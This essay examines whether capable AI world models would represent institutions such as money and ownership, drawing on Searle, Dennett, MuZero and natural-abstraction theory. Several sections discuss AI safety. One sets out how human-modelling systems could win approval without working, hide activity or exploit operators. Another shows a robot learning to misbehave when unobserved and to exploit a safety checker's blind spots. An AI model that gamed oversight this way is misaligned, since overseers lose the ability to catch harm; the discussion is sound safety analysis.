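# Whether a capable AI would understand human institutions, meanings and values

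## What would it mean for a world model to contain an institution?

Human institutions, such as money, property, marriage and law, exist because people collectively accept them. Whether a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system would understand them, and the meanings and values that go with them, is an open question in AI safety and philosophy. A system trained for one task can leave ownership out of its world model because nothing in the task depends on it, whereas one that buys things, makes appointments or writes to strangers regularly encounters ownership, promises and manners. It is unclear whether greater capability would be enough for such a system to understand them, or whether it would respect them if it did.

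### World models and their ontologies

A world model is the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what will follow, including the effects of the system's own actions. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the idea to a single operation, predicting the next state s′ from the current state s and an action a. The model supplies the probability p(s′ | s, a), and choosing the action is a separate task. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) considers this separation the main attraction of world models, because an agent can keep what it has learned about its surroundings when its goal changes. An accurate model of people therefore does not, by itself, specify how to treat them.

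A world model's ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories it uses to describe the world. A model whose ontology includes position, velocity, mass and brittleness can predict that a cup nudged off a table will fall and break. Those properties are nearly useless for predicting that a shopkeeper will refuse to sell wine to a boy of fifteen who has enough money. One model might predict the refusal from a statistical link between young faces and bottles that go back on the shelf. Another might represent the law on alcohol, the licence the shopkeeper could lose, and the difference between selling a bottle and merely handing it over. Both models make the same prediction about the boy, but their predictions may well differ for a young-looking woman of thirty who produces a passport.

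In current engineering, "world model" usually means only a model of physical scenes. Oh's tutorial is about robots and self-driving cars, and its opening illustration is a photograph of a diver in mid-air, from which a viewer can infer the pool below the frame and the coming splash. *Social World Models* (2025) adds beliefs, goals, moral values and emotions to what a model tracks, and describes traditional world models as covering "passive physical transitions". Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, compared work on the two and found the social work underdeveloped, especially on lasting norms, cultural change and structures of power. Theirs is a position paper, but the imbalance they describe fits the other authors' use of the term.

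Here "world model" means whatever inside a system does the predicting, whether the subject is a cup or a contract, so the term includes large language models. The narrow usage would settle the question too easily, because a video generator has no obvious need for the concept of marriage to render a convincing wedding, and few people would be surprised to learn that it lacked the concept. Chu and colleagues allow for the broader usage by listing a social world beside the physical, digital and scientific ones. They describe the social world as reflexive, meaning that people's beliefs about it change it, as when depositors ruin a bank by expecting it to fail. They also describe it as normative, meaning that shared conventions about what should happen help to govern what does.

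### Brute and institutional facts

The standard account of what an institution adds to the physical world comes from the philosopher John Searle. He distinguishes brute facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them, from institutional facts, which hold because people collectively accept them. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) contrasts the brute fact that there is snow near the summit of Everest with the institutional fact that the paper in his pocket is a five-dollar bill. A person who denies that the bill is money is wrong, but it would not be money if nobody took it to be. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) offers a rough test for telling them apart, which is to ask whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The pull between the earth and the moon could have existed without them, but a citizenship or a baseball score could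 not.

People who grow up among institutional facts easily overlook them. Searle gives the example of ordering a beer in a Paris café. The waiter brings a beer that belongs to the café, not to him. The café employs him, must post its prices and holds a licence from the French state. The customer is there lawfully only because he carries a valid passport. Even a complete physical description of the scene would include none of these facts.

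Searle bases his explanation on a distinction between two kinds of rules. Some rules regulate an activity that could exist without them, such as the rule to drive on the right. Others, which he calls constitutive rules, create the activity they govern. Without the rules of chess, for example, people could push bits of wood around a board, but they wouldn't be playing chess. Searle gives constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C".

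In Searle's banknote example of the formula, X is a bill issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, Y is money, and C is the United States. Y is a status that no chemical analysis of the paper would detect. Unlike a knife, which cuts because of its shape and hardness, the note buys groceries because people accept it as money. This acceptance brings rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. The holder may pay with the note, and others have reason not to take it from him. C is the context in which the acceptance holds. In a village where nobody takes dollars, the holder can't buy food with the note, even though the paper hasn't changed. The formula also excludes a perfect forgery, which has the same fibre and ink as a real note but is not an X because the Bureau never issued it. A model that sorted notes by appearance alone could not represent that difference.

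The Bureau is an institution too, so the X in this example is not purely physical. Searle's formula is meant to apply repeatedly, with the Y of one step becoming the X of the next. Certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and in Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* a certain sort of contract counts as getting married. Money is also connected to bank accounts, employers and income tax, so a world model could hardly contain money alone.

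Searle came to accept that most money has no physical existence, so an AI could not find it by looking. A bank's computers hold records that represent the money but are not the money itself. He compares this to blindfold chess, where the players need no pieces. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) offers a small computational parallel. It describes an experiment in which researchers could read the state of an Othello board from the internal activity of a language model trained to play the game. A position in Othello exists only under the rules of Othello, so on Searle's account it is already a very modest institutional fact. Gupta and Pruthi note that other studies of game-playing models found something more like a collection of rules of thumb.

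How much a world model must represent to contain an institution depends on a dispute about Searle's theory. Searle imagines a village whose wall decays until only a line of stones remains, while the villagers go on treating the line as a boundary. A purely physical model would predict that people step over it, and experience would correct that prediction. Some critics of Searle hold that actions and incentives fully account for borders, money and property, so a model that accurately tracked what happens to people who cross the stones would already contain the institution. Searle replies that the participants must represent the status itself. In his example, a dog that sees a man carry a ball over a line could learn to bark at the sight, but it does not see a touchdown, even though the same light reaches its eyes as ours. On his view, a model could track all the behaviour that the boundary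 produces and still not contain the boundary.

### The twitch and the wink

Much of what matters in human life is less formal than money. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took his best-known illustration from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one in an involuntary twitch and the other as a signal to a friend. The movements are identical, so a camera recording would not distinguish them. But the winker, as Geertz (1973) explains in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, is deliberately passing a particular message to a particular person, in a code that others share, without anyone else present noticing. A third boy then makes the same movement to mock the winker's clumsiness. He might practise it beforehand in front of a mirror, in which case he is rehearsing rather than twitching, winking or mocking.

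Ryle called a report that a boy contracted his eyelid a thin description. A thick description gives the meaning of the act within the codes that the people present share. That meaning helps predict what happens next. If the boy winked at a friend, the friend may slip out of the room. If his eye twitched, somebody may ask whether it hurts. If he was parodying a wink and the onlookers take it for a real one, nobody laughs.

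Geertz's wording is close to Searle's, since he too writes of a movement that "counts as" a signal where a public code exists, but he was more doubtful about rules. He thought the word "code" made the anthropologist sound like a cipher clerk, when the work is closer to a literary critic's. He also rejected the view that describing a culture means writing out the rules that would let an outsider pass for a native. On Geertz's view of meaning, a world model would need more than a long table of gestures and their translations, because such a table would include winks but not parodies of them.

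### Norms, sanctions and values

A norm is a standard of acceptable behaviour that a group upholds by approval and sanction. A sanction is any response that penalises a breach of a norm, from silence to punishment. A value is something a person or group considers worth pursuing or protecting, as distinct from what they happen to choose.

In a bakery, the norm is that customers wait their turn. The sanction for pushing in is a cough, a glare or the baker's refusal to serve. The value behind the norm may be fairness, though some people in the queue may only want a quiet morning, and a man who pushes in to catch a train may value fairness as much as anyone. Some regularities are not norms. Most customers may come before noon, for example, but nobody scolds the one who comes at four. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built much of his account of law on this difference between a habit and a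 rule. Zhang and colleagues place personal values in the individual, alongside beliefs and goals, and norms in the group. A model of one person's mind could therefore miss a norm, and a group can keep enforcing a norm that many of its members privately dislike.

Outsiders can find it hard to recognise a sanction. Geertz retells a story, set in the highlands of central Morocco in 1912, about a Jewish trader named Cohen. Robbers from a tribe in revolt against the French killed two of his visitors and took his goods. Local custom entitled him to an indemnity of four or five times the value of what he had lost. He went with a friendly sheikh and some armed men and seized the robbers' flock, and after long talks the robbers' tribe agreed to damages of five hundred sheep. The French, who had officially abolished the trade pact behind his claim, saw him coming from rebel country with the sheep.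 Although he told them what the sheep were for, they accused him of spying for the rebels, jailed him and took the animals.

### Four achievements

A bicycle is leaning unlocked outside a shop. Examining its atoms would not reveal who owns it. The claim that an AI system "understands" this situation could mean any of four things: that it predicts what people will do, that it represents the concept of ownership, which explains what they do, that it uses this concept when choosing an action, or that it respects ownership.

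Suppose a system has watched the street through a camera for a year. It predicts that passers-by will leave the bicycle alone and that the woman who went into the shop ten minutes ago will ride away on it. It could make these predictions without any model of ownership, using the crude rule that whoever arrives on a bicycle leaves on it. This rule fails when the woman sells the bicycle to the shopkeeper across the counter, because a different person will now ride it home even though nothing about the bicycle has physically changed.

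Gupta and Pruthi discuss a purer case of prediction without the concept that explains the outcome. Their example, taken from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. An observer could follow every domino and correctly predict which ones will stay standing when the input is 641, without having the idea that explains the pattern, which is that 641 is prime. One could add primality to the model as another state, but Gupta and Pruthi object that the notion of a world model then explains less and becomes harder to refute. That is a fair objection to treating world models as a theory of understanding, but it matters less here, where the question is whether a particular model has ownership among its states.

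A system represents who owns a bicycle if it has an internal state that stands for the owner, changes when the bicycle is sold or given away, stays the same when it is lent or stolen, and affects the system's predictions accordingly. A system can have the general concept of ownership without knowing who owns a particular thing. Searle, in *Status Functions and Institutional Facts*, distinguishes the institution of private property from the fact that a particular car is his, and a passer-by who doesn't know who owns a bicycle still knows that it isn't hers. A system that has the concept may still not use it when making a decision. It might say that a stranger may not take the bicycle, and give good reasons, but when told to get a parcel across town in ten minutes, rank every vehicle within reach by speed and put the bicycle first.

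A system uses the concept of ownership if ownership affects what it does, even if the effect isn't a decent one. A bicycle thief uses the concept skillfully when he waits until the owner is at the back of the shop, rides off at an easy pace to look like the owner, and files off the frame number before selling the bicycle. A system that considered who owned something only to predict who would give chase would be using the concept as the thief does.

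Respect means treating people's institutions and interests as limits on one's own action, even when they stand in the way of one's goal. On Searle's account, recognising that a bicycle is somebody's property gives one a reason to leave it alone that does not depend on what one wants. He thinks that, as far as anyone knows, only human beings act on such reasons. Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of respect, because fear of sanctions would produce it too. Leaving the bicycle alone when one needs it urgently and nobody would find out is stronger evidence.

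Even there, leaving the bicycle alone would not show that a system had a concept of ownership. A delivery robot whose makers had barred it from touching unattended objects would do the same without one. If a lorry began to reverse towards the wall, the robot would let it crush the bicycle. A system that respected the interests that ownership protects would move the bicycle or call into the shop.

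## How can a system excel at one task and be blind to the human world around it?

A chess player who resigns stops the clock and offers a handshake, and the game counts as lost even though nobody has been checkmated. Many club players find it rude when an opponent who is a queen down plays on for another hour. Chess programs can play far better than any human without including any of this in their world models.

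### Resignation in chess engines

The AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the program's neural network receives a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. Before each move, a search procedure applies the network to many possible continuations. The network starts from random settings and is trained to predict the moves and results of games the program plays against itself. Those games involve no nervous opponents or tournaments in which a draw would be enough, so representing such things would not improve the network's predictions.

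An engine can even resign without representing the act as a concession. The chess engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) resigns some training games when two of its estimates of the position cross a threshold, because searching a lost position wastes computing time. A mistaken resignation would record a loss where the engine could have drawn or won, so the designers disable resignation in a fifth of the games to keep measuring how often the rule is wrong. They accept a threshold only after at least 100 observations and if the upper confidence bound on the error rate is no more than 2.5%. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, describes a simpler rule for test matches between versions of the program. A game ends when both sides estimate the loser's chance of winning at below 5% for five consecutive turns. Neither program would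 have a reason to resign if computing time were unlimited.

Designers bring human resignation back when they want a program to play like a person. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, a program that models which moves people choose, how long they think and when they resign. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) follows Allie with a model that has separate outputs for whether a human will resign and for the spread of likely thinking times, from zero to 120 seconds, for every legal move. In a single position, it predicts a quick reply for a forced recapture and a long think for a dangerous sacrifice.

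These programs play the same game as AlphaZero, but their training rewards different things. An imitator makes more errors if it cannot distinguish a player about to resign from one who will play on, whereas training does not penalise a self-play engine for missing this difference. The imitator's resignation output is still only a prediction of behaviour. It might be based on how many pieces each side has left, without any representation of what it means to concede.

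The same pattern appears outside games. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. A legal dispute over the rights to a protein doesn't change its shape, so a representation of patents would not improve AlphaFold's predictions.

### What training has to keep

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, shows the mechanism clearly because it had to learn its own model of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three connected functions. The first turns the observed board into a hidden state, a set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win. During training, the model runs five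 moves ahead, and the training procedure compares its predictions with the moves the search preferred, the rewards received and the final result.

MuZero is not trained to reconstruct the board from its hidden state. If the input included the colour of the wooden squares, the network could lose that information without increasing its error, because colour never affects who wins. MuZero still matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, without being given the rules that AlphaZero had.

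An objective of this kind determines what a network must keep. It does not guarantee that everything else disappears, and traces of the colour might survive by accident. But most networks have limited capacity, and Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a learning agent should spend it on whatever helps planning. His criterion uses the Bellman update, the standard way to calculate what an action is worth:

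worth of action a in state s = r(s, a) + γ × expected worth of the next state

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Two models are equivalent for planning if they give the same updates for the policies and value estimates under consideration. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that a model can ignore many aspects of the environment and still satisfy a version of this condition, which is enough to yield the best possible policy.

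The strictest rule for discarding information without loss is a relation called bisimulation. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the definition. An agent may merge two states, s and t, if two conditions hold for every action a:

1. r(s, a) = r(t, a), so the action earns the same reward in both states.
2. For every group C of merged states, the action has the same probability of leading into C from s as from t.

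The second condition prevents the agent from merging states that look alike now but lead to different rewards later.

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) illustrates the idea with a room of dirty dishes. An abstraction can keep each dish's position and how dirty it is, and ignore the wallpaper. Suppose a dishwashing robot flicks gravy at the wall. Washing dishes earns the same reward whether the wall is stained or clean, so the abstraction treats the two states as one, and the robot's model does not record the stain.

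### When a bicycle's owner enters the model

For example, a delivery robot might gain 10 points for a delivery and lose 1 for each step. An unlocked bicycle is blocking the pavement. If the robot throws it aside, the route takes 5 steps and scores 5. If it goes round, the route takes 7 steps and scores 3. Both scores are the same whether or not the bicycle belongs to anyone, so the robot can treat all bicycles alike and still choose the highest-scoring route every time.

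Now let the designers add a penalty c for throwing a bicycle that has an owner.

| Penalty c | Throw a bicycle without an owner | Throw a bicycle with an owner | Go round | Best choice if it has an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Throw |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Throw |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Go round |

Throwing an owned bicycle aside returns 5 − c, so the detour is better only if c exceeds 2. Only then does the robot need to distinguish owned bicycles from unowned ones to choose the best route. Strict bisimulation separates the two whenever c is above zero, because their rewards differ. With a penalty of 1, the robot could therefore need to know which bicycles are owned to predict its rewards accurately, but still throw every bicycle aside.

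Even a penalty above 2 may not teach the robot about ownership. Suppose c is 3 and half the bicycles in its way have owners. A robot that cannot tell which bicycles have owners does best by throwing them all, and averages 3.5. A robot that can tell averages 4. If nine bicycles in ten have owners, the first robot does best by going round them all, and scores 3, while the second averages 3.2. If every bicycle has an owner, being able to tell gives no advantage. A robot trained in such a city could learn to avoid bicycles without learning a concept of ownership that it might apply to a pram or a parked wheelchair.

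The effect of the penalty also depends on how often it is applied. If the penalty is 8 but applies only when somebody reports the incident, which happens one time in five, the average penalty for throwing a bicycle is 1.6, and throwing still brings more reward than going round. A robot that could tell watched streets from empty ones would get even more reward by going round bicycles on watched streets and throwing them on empty ones. Training on this reward would then favour robots that represent whether witnesses are present.

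Rosas's analysis implies that even a more capable robot need not recover the missing distinction if there is no penalty for ignoring ownership. He divides the error in an agent's estimates of worth into two parts, one from solving the simplified problem badly and one from the simplification itself. He proposes that the agent refine its abstraction when the first part has shrunk to about the size of the second. In tests on small standard problems, agents that followed this rule came close to the best possible performance while discarding much of the available information. Without a penalty, ignoring ownership causes no error of the second kind, so practice alone would never give the robot a reason to take ownership into account again.

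A system with limited capacity can also lose distinctions that do matter. Rosas's method optimises an objective that averages the penalty for each simplification over the situations in the agent's data, so a rare situation has little effect. In some cities, people chain up a white-painted bicycle where a cyclist has died. If one bicycle in a thousand were such a memorial and moving it carried a penalty of 100, confusing it with the others would add only about 0.1 to the robot's average penalty per delivery. A learner short of capacity might reduce its average penalty more by representing kerbs accurately.

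All these calculations stop when the parcel arrives. If the robot kept earning for months, an angry owner might complain, the council might withdraw the robot's permit, and later deliveries would earn nothing. Ownership would then affect future states, and the second condition for merging would fail without any special penalty. But this works only if the training environment contains owners who complain. If the simulation had streets, parcels and bicycles but no people, extending the robot's earnings from a single trip to a year would not make it any less blind to ownership.

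### The case for leaving people out

Some AI safety researchers think this kind of blindness could be useful. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more work on safe AI that does not use human models, meaning models grounded in human preferences or other aspects of human thought and behaviour. A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a powerful system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to check that the system was not reasoning about anything else.

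Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about independent checking. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its engineers test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with persuasive supporting evidence. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI could not have tailored it to what the engineers would approve. If the AI does model people, it may have found a design that wins approval, which is easier to produce than one that works. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers, and whose mark increasingly reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

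Kumar and Garrabrant concede that some of this problem would remain. Engineers who reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again will eventually accept a design, possibly one with a flaw they failed to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure towards unnoticed flaws to be weaker, because it acts only when the engineers intervene, whereas a system that optimises against its own model of human approval does so continually.

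Their other main argument is that mistakes in building a system would do less damage if it contained little information about people. If a programming error reversed the sign of its objective, a system built to solve puzzles would fail to solve them, but one built around human preferences might pursue whatever people most dislike. They also write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," and that a good psychological model would help a misdirected system hide its activity or exploit its operators' oversights.

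Both arguments concern harms that depend on information about people. The robot that throws the bicycle needs no such information, and neither would a system that designed a chemical plant without representing the village downstream. Withholding information about people from an AI could therefore make it worse at deceiving them without preventing it from harming them through carelessness.

### How people get back in

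Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to keep human information out of an AI system. The specification for a transit system, for example, contains assumptions about where passengers live, how far they will walk and how long they will wait. Even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who composed them. So does AlphaFold's training data, because which protein structures are known depends partly on which proteins biologists thought worth studying. Such traces fall far short of a psychological model, and Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with how much human information a system receives, as well as whether it receives any. They suggest that a system trained in an automatically generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

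A system can also learn about people from how it is supervised. A proof-checking program can check a mathematical AI's proofs while revealing almost nothing about mathematicians. If people also grade the reasoning behind the proofs, perhaps to catch dangerous habits early, their grades carry information about what people notice and approve of. The system can learn more about its overseers when they supervise it more closely. Even a system confined to scientific work could have reason to learn about people. If it pursued goals of its own and needed more computers, it would have to deal with the people who own them.

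The most serious objection here is that a system without human concepts cannot follow instructions that depend on them. A robot cannot follow "Don't touch anything that belongs to somebody else" if its model doesn't distinguish owned things from ownerless ones. Its designers would have to translate the instruction into features the model does contain, and Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. A list of things not to touch might include bicycles, prams and wheelchairs but omit flowers tied to a lamp post.

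As a partial remedy, Kumar and Garrabrant mention limiting an AI's side effects with a measure that does not refer to human wishes. A robot penalised for every object it moved would go round the bicycle without any concept of ownership. It would also go round an empty crisp packet, and it would have a reason to leave the bicycle in the path of a reversing lorry. Kumar and Garrabrant think such measures make most sense for agents acting directly in the real world, and that those agents will probably need human models anyway.

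They do not present their case as decisive. It is strongest for tasks such as Go or theorem proving, where a rule can settle whether an answer is correct and the system doesn't have to move around people. Existing narrow systems show that high performance on these tasks does not require a model of people. A delivery robot's task sounds just as narrow, but the robot works on a public pavement, where it has to deal with pedestrians.

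### World models as safety checks

In a different safety proposal, the world model checks what another AI intends to do. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that such a model must include human society. He starts with a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, its users can be sure of only those 120 answers. People trust a pocket calculator because engineers can show, from a theory of how it works, that it will multiply any pair of numbers. Worden holds that large neural networks resemble the table, so testing cannot make them safe. He proposes putting a network inside a larger system that predicts the consequences of the network's actions and can veto them.

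Worden overstates how opaque neural networks are. The Othello experiment produced at least part of a theory of how one network works, and its results are hard to reconcile with his claim that language models have no world models at all. But his argument about what a safety check must contain doesn't depend on either claim, because it is based on the observation that AI systems can do harm through society as well as through physical events, and that a check cannot veto harm it does not predict.

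Suppose the delivery robot's plan has to pass such a check. If the check uses a purely physical model, the plan passes, because the model predicts that the bicycle will land undamaged on the grass two metres away. A model that also includes owners would predict that a woman will come out of the shop, fail to find her bicycle and perhaps miss a hospital appointment.

Worden describes a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that could serve as this kind of check. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would form theories from evidence and answer questions about what a proposed action might cause, giving several possible answers with a probability for each. It would not act on the world. Worden notes that Bengio does not say explicitly whether the world model would cover social and mental life, but believes Bengio intends it to.

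Worden considers building the social part a daunting research problem. Newton's mechanics makes precise predictions from a few assumptions, and physicists know roughly where it stops working. Theories in history, psychology and economics have vaguer limits, and many imply that people are hard to predict. A probabilistic check could allow for this by assigning wide ranges of outcomes, but Worden expects it would then block more actions. For instance, it might stop the robot from moving a flattened cardboard box because somebody may be sleeping on it.

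Worden's check would need the kind of human models that Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid, including a model of what users are thinking. One possible compromise is to divide the work between two systems. One, trained without human information, would propose designs or actions. The other, which would have a detailed model of society, would assess them but take no action itself. The first system could not tailor its proposals to human judges, and the second could not directly carry out a manipulative plan.

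This division would hold only while the assessments stayed out of the first system's training. If developers used each veto as a training signal, it would work like the penalty c in the robot's calculation, and the first system would do better by representing whatever predicted a veto. That might be ownership, but it might equally be a quirk of the checking model. For example, if the checking model tended to miss bicycles in poor light, the robot would do best to avoid a veto by waiting until dusk.

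## Would a powerful predictor need human concepts at all?

Worden assumes that a safety check would need a model of society to predict what people will do. A powerful enough predictor might do this with physics alone, and could then foresee the outcome of every sale and lawsuit without having the concept of a sale or a lawsuit. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines Martians who can do this, and argues that they would still be missing something.

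### The Martians and the stockbroker

Dennett, a philosopher of mind, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. A cook relies on physics to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Somebody who sets an alarm clock assumes that it will ring as its makers intended, and may not know whether it contains springs or silicon chips. To predict people, Dennett recommends the intentional stance, which means working out what a rational agent in their position ought to believe and want, and predicting that they will act accordingly. A chess player who does this can ignore most of an opponent's legal moves, because perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable.

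Dennett's Martians, an idea he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, need only physics to predict what people do. They see Wall Street as moving particles, and calculate days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. Before a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they have worked out how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate.

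But the broker could have dialled with his other hand or spoken with a sore throat, or a colleague could have made the call, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett compares this to a car engine. Any device that fitted the socket and did the spark plug's job could replace it, and anyone who doesn't realise this doesn't understand the engine. Orders for shares fit what he calls "societal sockets" in the same way. Martians who know only what the broker's body did have missed a real pattern, because they don't know which changes would have made a difference.

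The Martians could calculate each alternative separately and find that the shares change hands every time. That would give them a list of movements, such as a phone call, a typed message and a nod across a trading floor, but no physical property that they all share and a sneeze lacks. To describe the list without writing out every item, the Martians would need the category "order for 500 shares" or something equivalent.

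Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. The caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after tracing an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The human knew nothing about the junction, so the human's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

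Dennett admits that the contest is flawed, because a Martian who bets against a human already treats that human as having beliefs and desires. He concludes that the Martians might not apply these concepts to us but must have them, because beings that theorise and communicate have to see themselves as believing and wanting things. This is plausible for an AI that negotiates with other agents, but less obvious for a program that only produces forecasts, which may have no view of itself.

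Beliefs and desires are also not enough to account for an institution. Suppose the broker's licence lapsed at noon and nobody has told him. A predictor using the intentional stance would correctly predict that he will telephone, because he believes he can place an order and wants to. But whether the 500 shares change hands may depend on whether he still has a licence, and he is wrong about that.

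### Changing the carrier

Dennett's argument suggests a test for whether a system represents an institutional fact. The tester changes the physical event that carries the fact, keeps the fact the same, and checks whether the system still predicts the same outcome. The tester then changes the fact while keeping the physical event almost the same, and checks whether the prediction changes. In a market that rejects orders from unlicensed brokers, the cases for the broker might look like this.

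| What happens | Physical event | Valid order? | Shares bought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker telephones | Original | Yes | Yes |
| He types the order into an app | Very different | Yes | Yes |
| He telephones after his licence lapses | Almost identical | No | No |
| He says the same words in a training exercise | Almost identical | No | No |

A model that had only learned what orders usually sound like would get the second case wrong, and probably the last two. A model that had memorized many examples might pass because it had already seen all four cases, so the tester needs ways of giving an order that are new to the model, such as sign language over a video link.

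The Martians would pass every case if they knew the full physical state each time. To make them fail, the tester would have to withhold the physical details, say only that a licensed broker has placed a valid order, and ask what will happen to the shares. With no physical state to calculate from, the Martians could try to average over every physical way of placing a valid order, but they would first need to know which physical events count as placing one.

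### Why a real predictor must summarise

No machine could work as the Martians do. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the AI alignment researcher illustrates one obstacle with billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's direction. If an initial error of one nanometre doubled at every collision, it would exceed a metre after thirty collisions, and particles in a stock exchange collide far more often than that in a single morning.

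Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asks why there is any uncertainty if the laws of physics are deterministic. Wentworth answers that the observer is part of the world, and a person's body doesn't contain enough atoms to record its own state and the state of everything else. Many different arrangements of the billiard table therefore look the same to the person watching, but they soon lead to different outcomes. A data centre has more atoms than a person, but it is still a tiny part of the world it would have to record.

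Computing time is limited as well as memory. Dennett notes that when engineers give a system ten per cent more inputs, or more words to recognise, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. He infers that the brain must use compact representations it can recombine, because it handles an almost unlimited range of situations with a finite number of cells. The same reasoning applies to any AI that predicts people quickly enough to be useful.

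A limited predictor must therefore work with summaries, but they need not be the ones people use, because good performance alone does not determine how a system represents the world. Wentworth points out that a system could perform perfectly while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, with what looks like noise in between.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives reasons to expect some summaries rather than others. He divides it into three claims: many kinds of mind shaped by selection pressure in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the abstractions that people use, and they mostly consist of information that remains relevant at a distance. For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but someone across the room needs only six numbers to know where it is and which way it points.

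The third claim has mathematical support. Where things directly affect only their neighbours, information has to pass through many steps to travel far. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" shows that, in the limit, only information conserved almost perfectly at each step reaches the far end. The rest is lost in noise, so it is of no use to a distant observer.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a result about two minds. They imagine agents called Alice and Bob who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

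1. Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, either part tells one nothing more about the other.
2. Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0. Either part on its own is enough to work out Λ. H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The standard example is a gas at an even temperature. Anyone can measure the temperature from a small region in one corner or from another across the room, which gives redundancy. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region provides almost no information about the motion in the other, which gives mediation.

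A banknote's status can play the same role. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government has withdrawn an old note. Shops accept a valid note 98% of the time and a withdrawn one 2% of the time, because cashiers make mistakes. Two shops in distant towns therefore each accept the note half the time overall. Both accept it 48% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if their decisions were unrelated, because the note's status affects both. Once the status is known, the remaining errors are independent, so mediation holds exactly.

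Redundancy holds approximately. Before anybody tries to spend the note, its status is uncertain by one bit. One attempted purchase reduces this uncertainty to 0.14 bits on average, and three attempts in the same town reduce it to less than 0.01. An observer in either town can therefore work out the status without information from the other town.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob could use to explain how the two parts, X₁ and X₂, are related. Bob's variable must carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and this includes Alice's variable because it can be recovered from either part. With three attempted purchases in each town, the theorem guarantees that Bob's variable would leave at most about 0.017 bits of uncertainty about the note's status.

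They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob might use the whole of X₁ as his explanation, or the whole of X₂, so the guarantee holds only if Alice's variable can be recovered from each of them alone.

Bob's freedom to choose his variable is also the main limit on what the theorem shows about minds. If his variable is a complete record of every atom in the first town, it determines whether the note is valid, but Bob has no separate idea of validity and might need a vast calculation to work it out from the record. The theorem applies to the Martians even though they lack the concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable Bob could use. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

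The guarantee also covers only what affects the chosen observations. A perfect forgery would pass in both towns, so a variable that predicts what cashiers accept need not distinguish it from a genuine note. To capture that distinction, X₁ and X₂ would have to include something like the serial numbers in a central bank's files. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth also acknowledged in the interview that his framework could not yet handle mathematical abstractions such as groups.

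### Do different networks converge?

If the hypothesis is right, systems that learn separately should come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks do this as they become more capable, and called the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the hypothesis treats images and text as projections of one underlying reality, so models trained on either should approach the same statistical picture of it.

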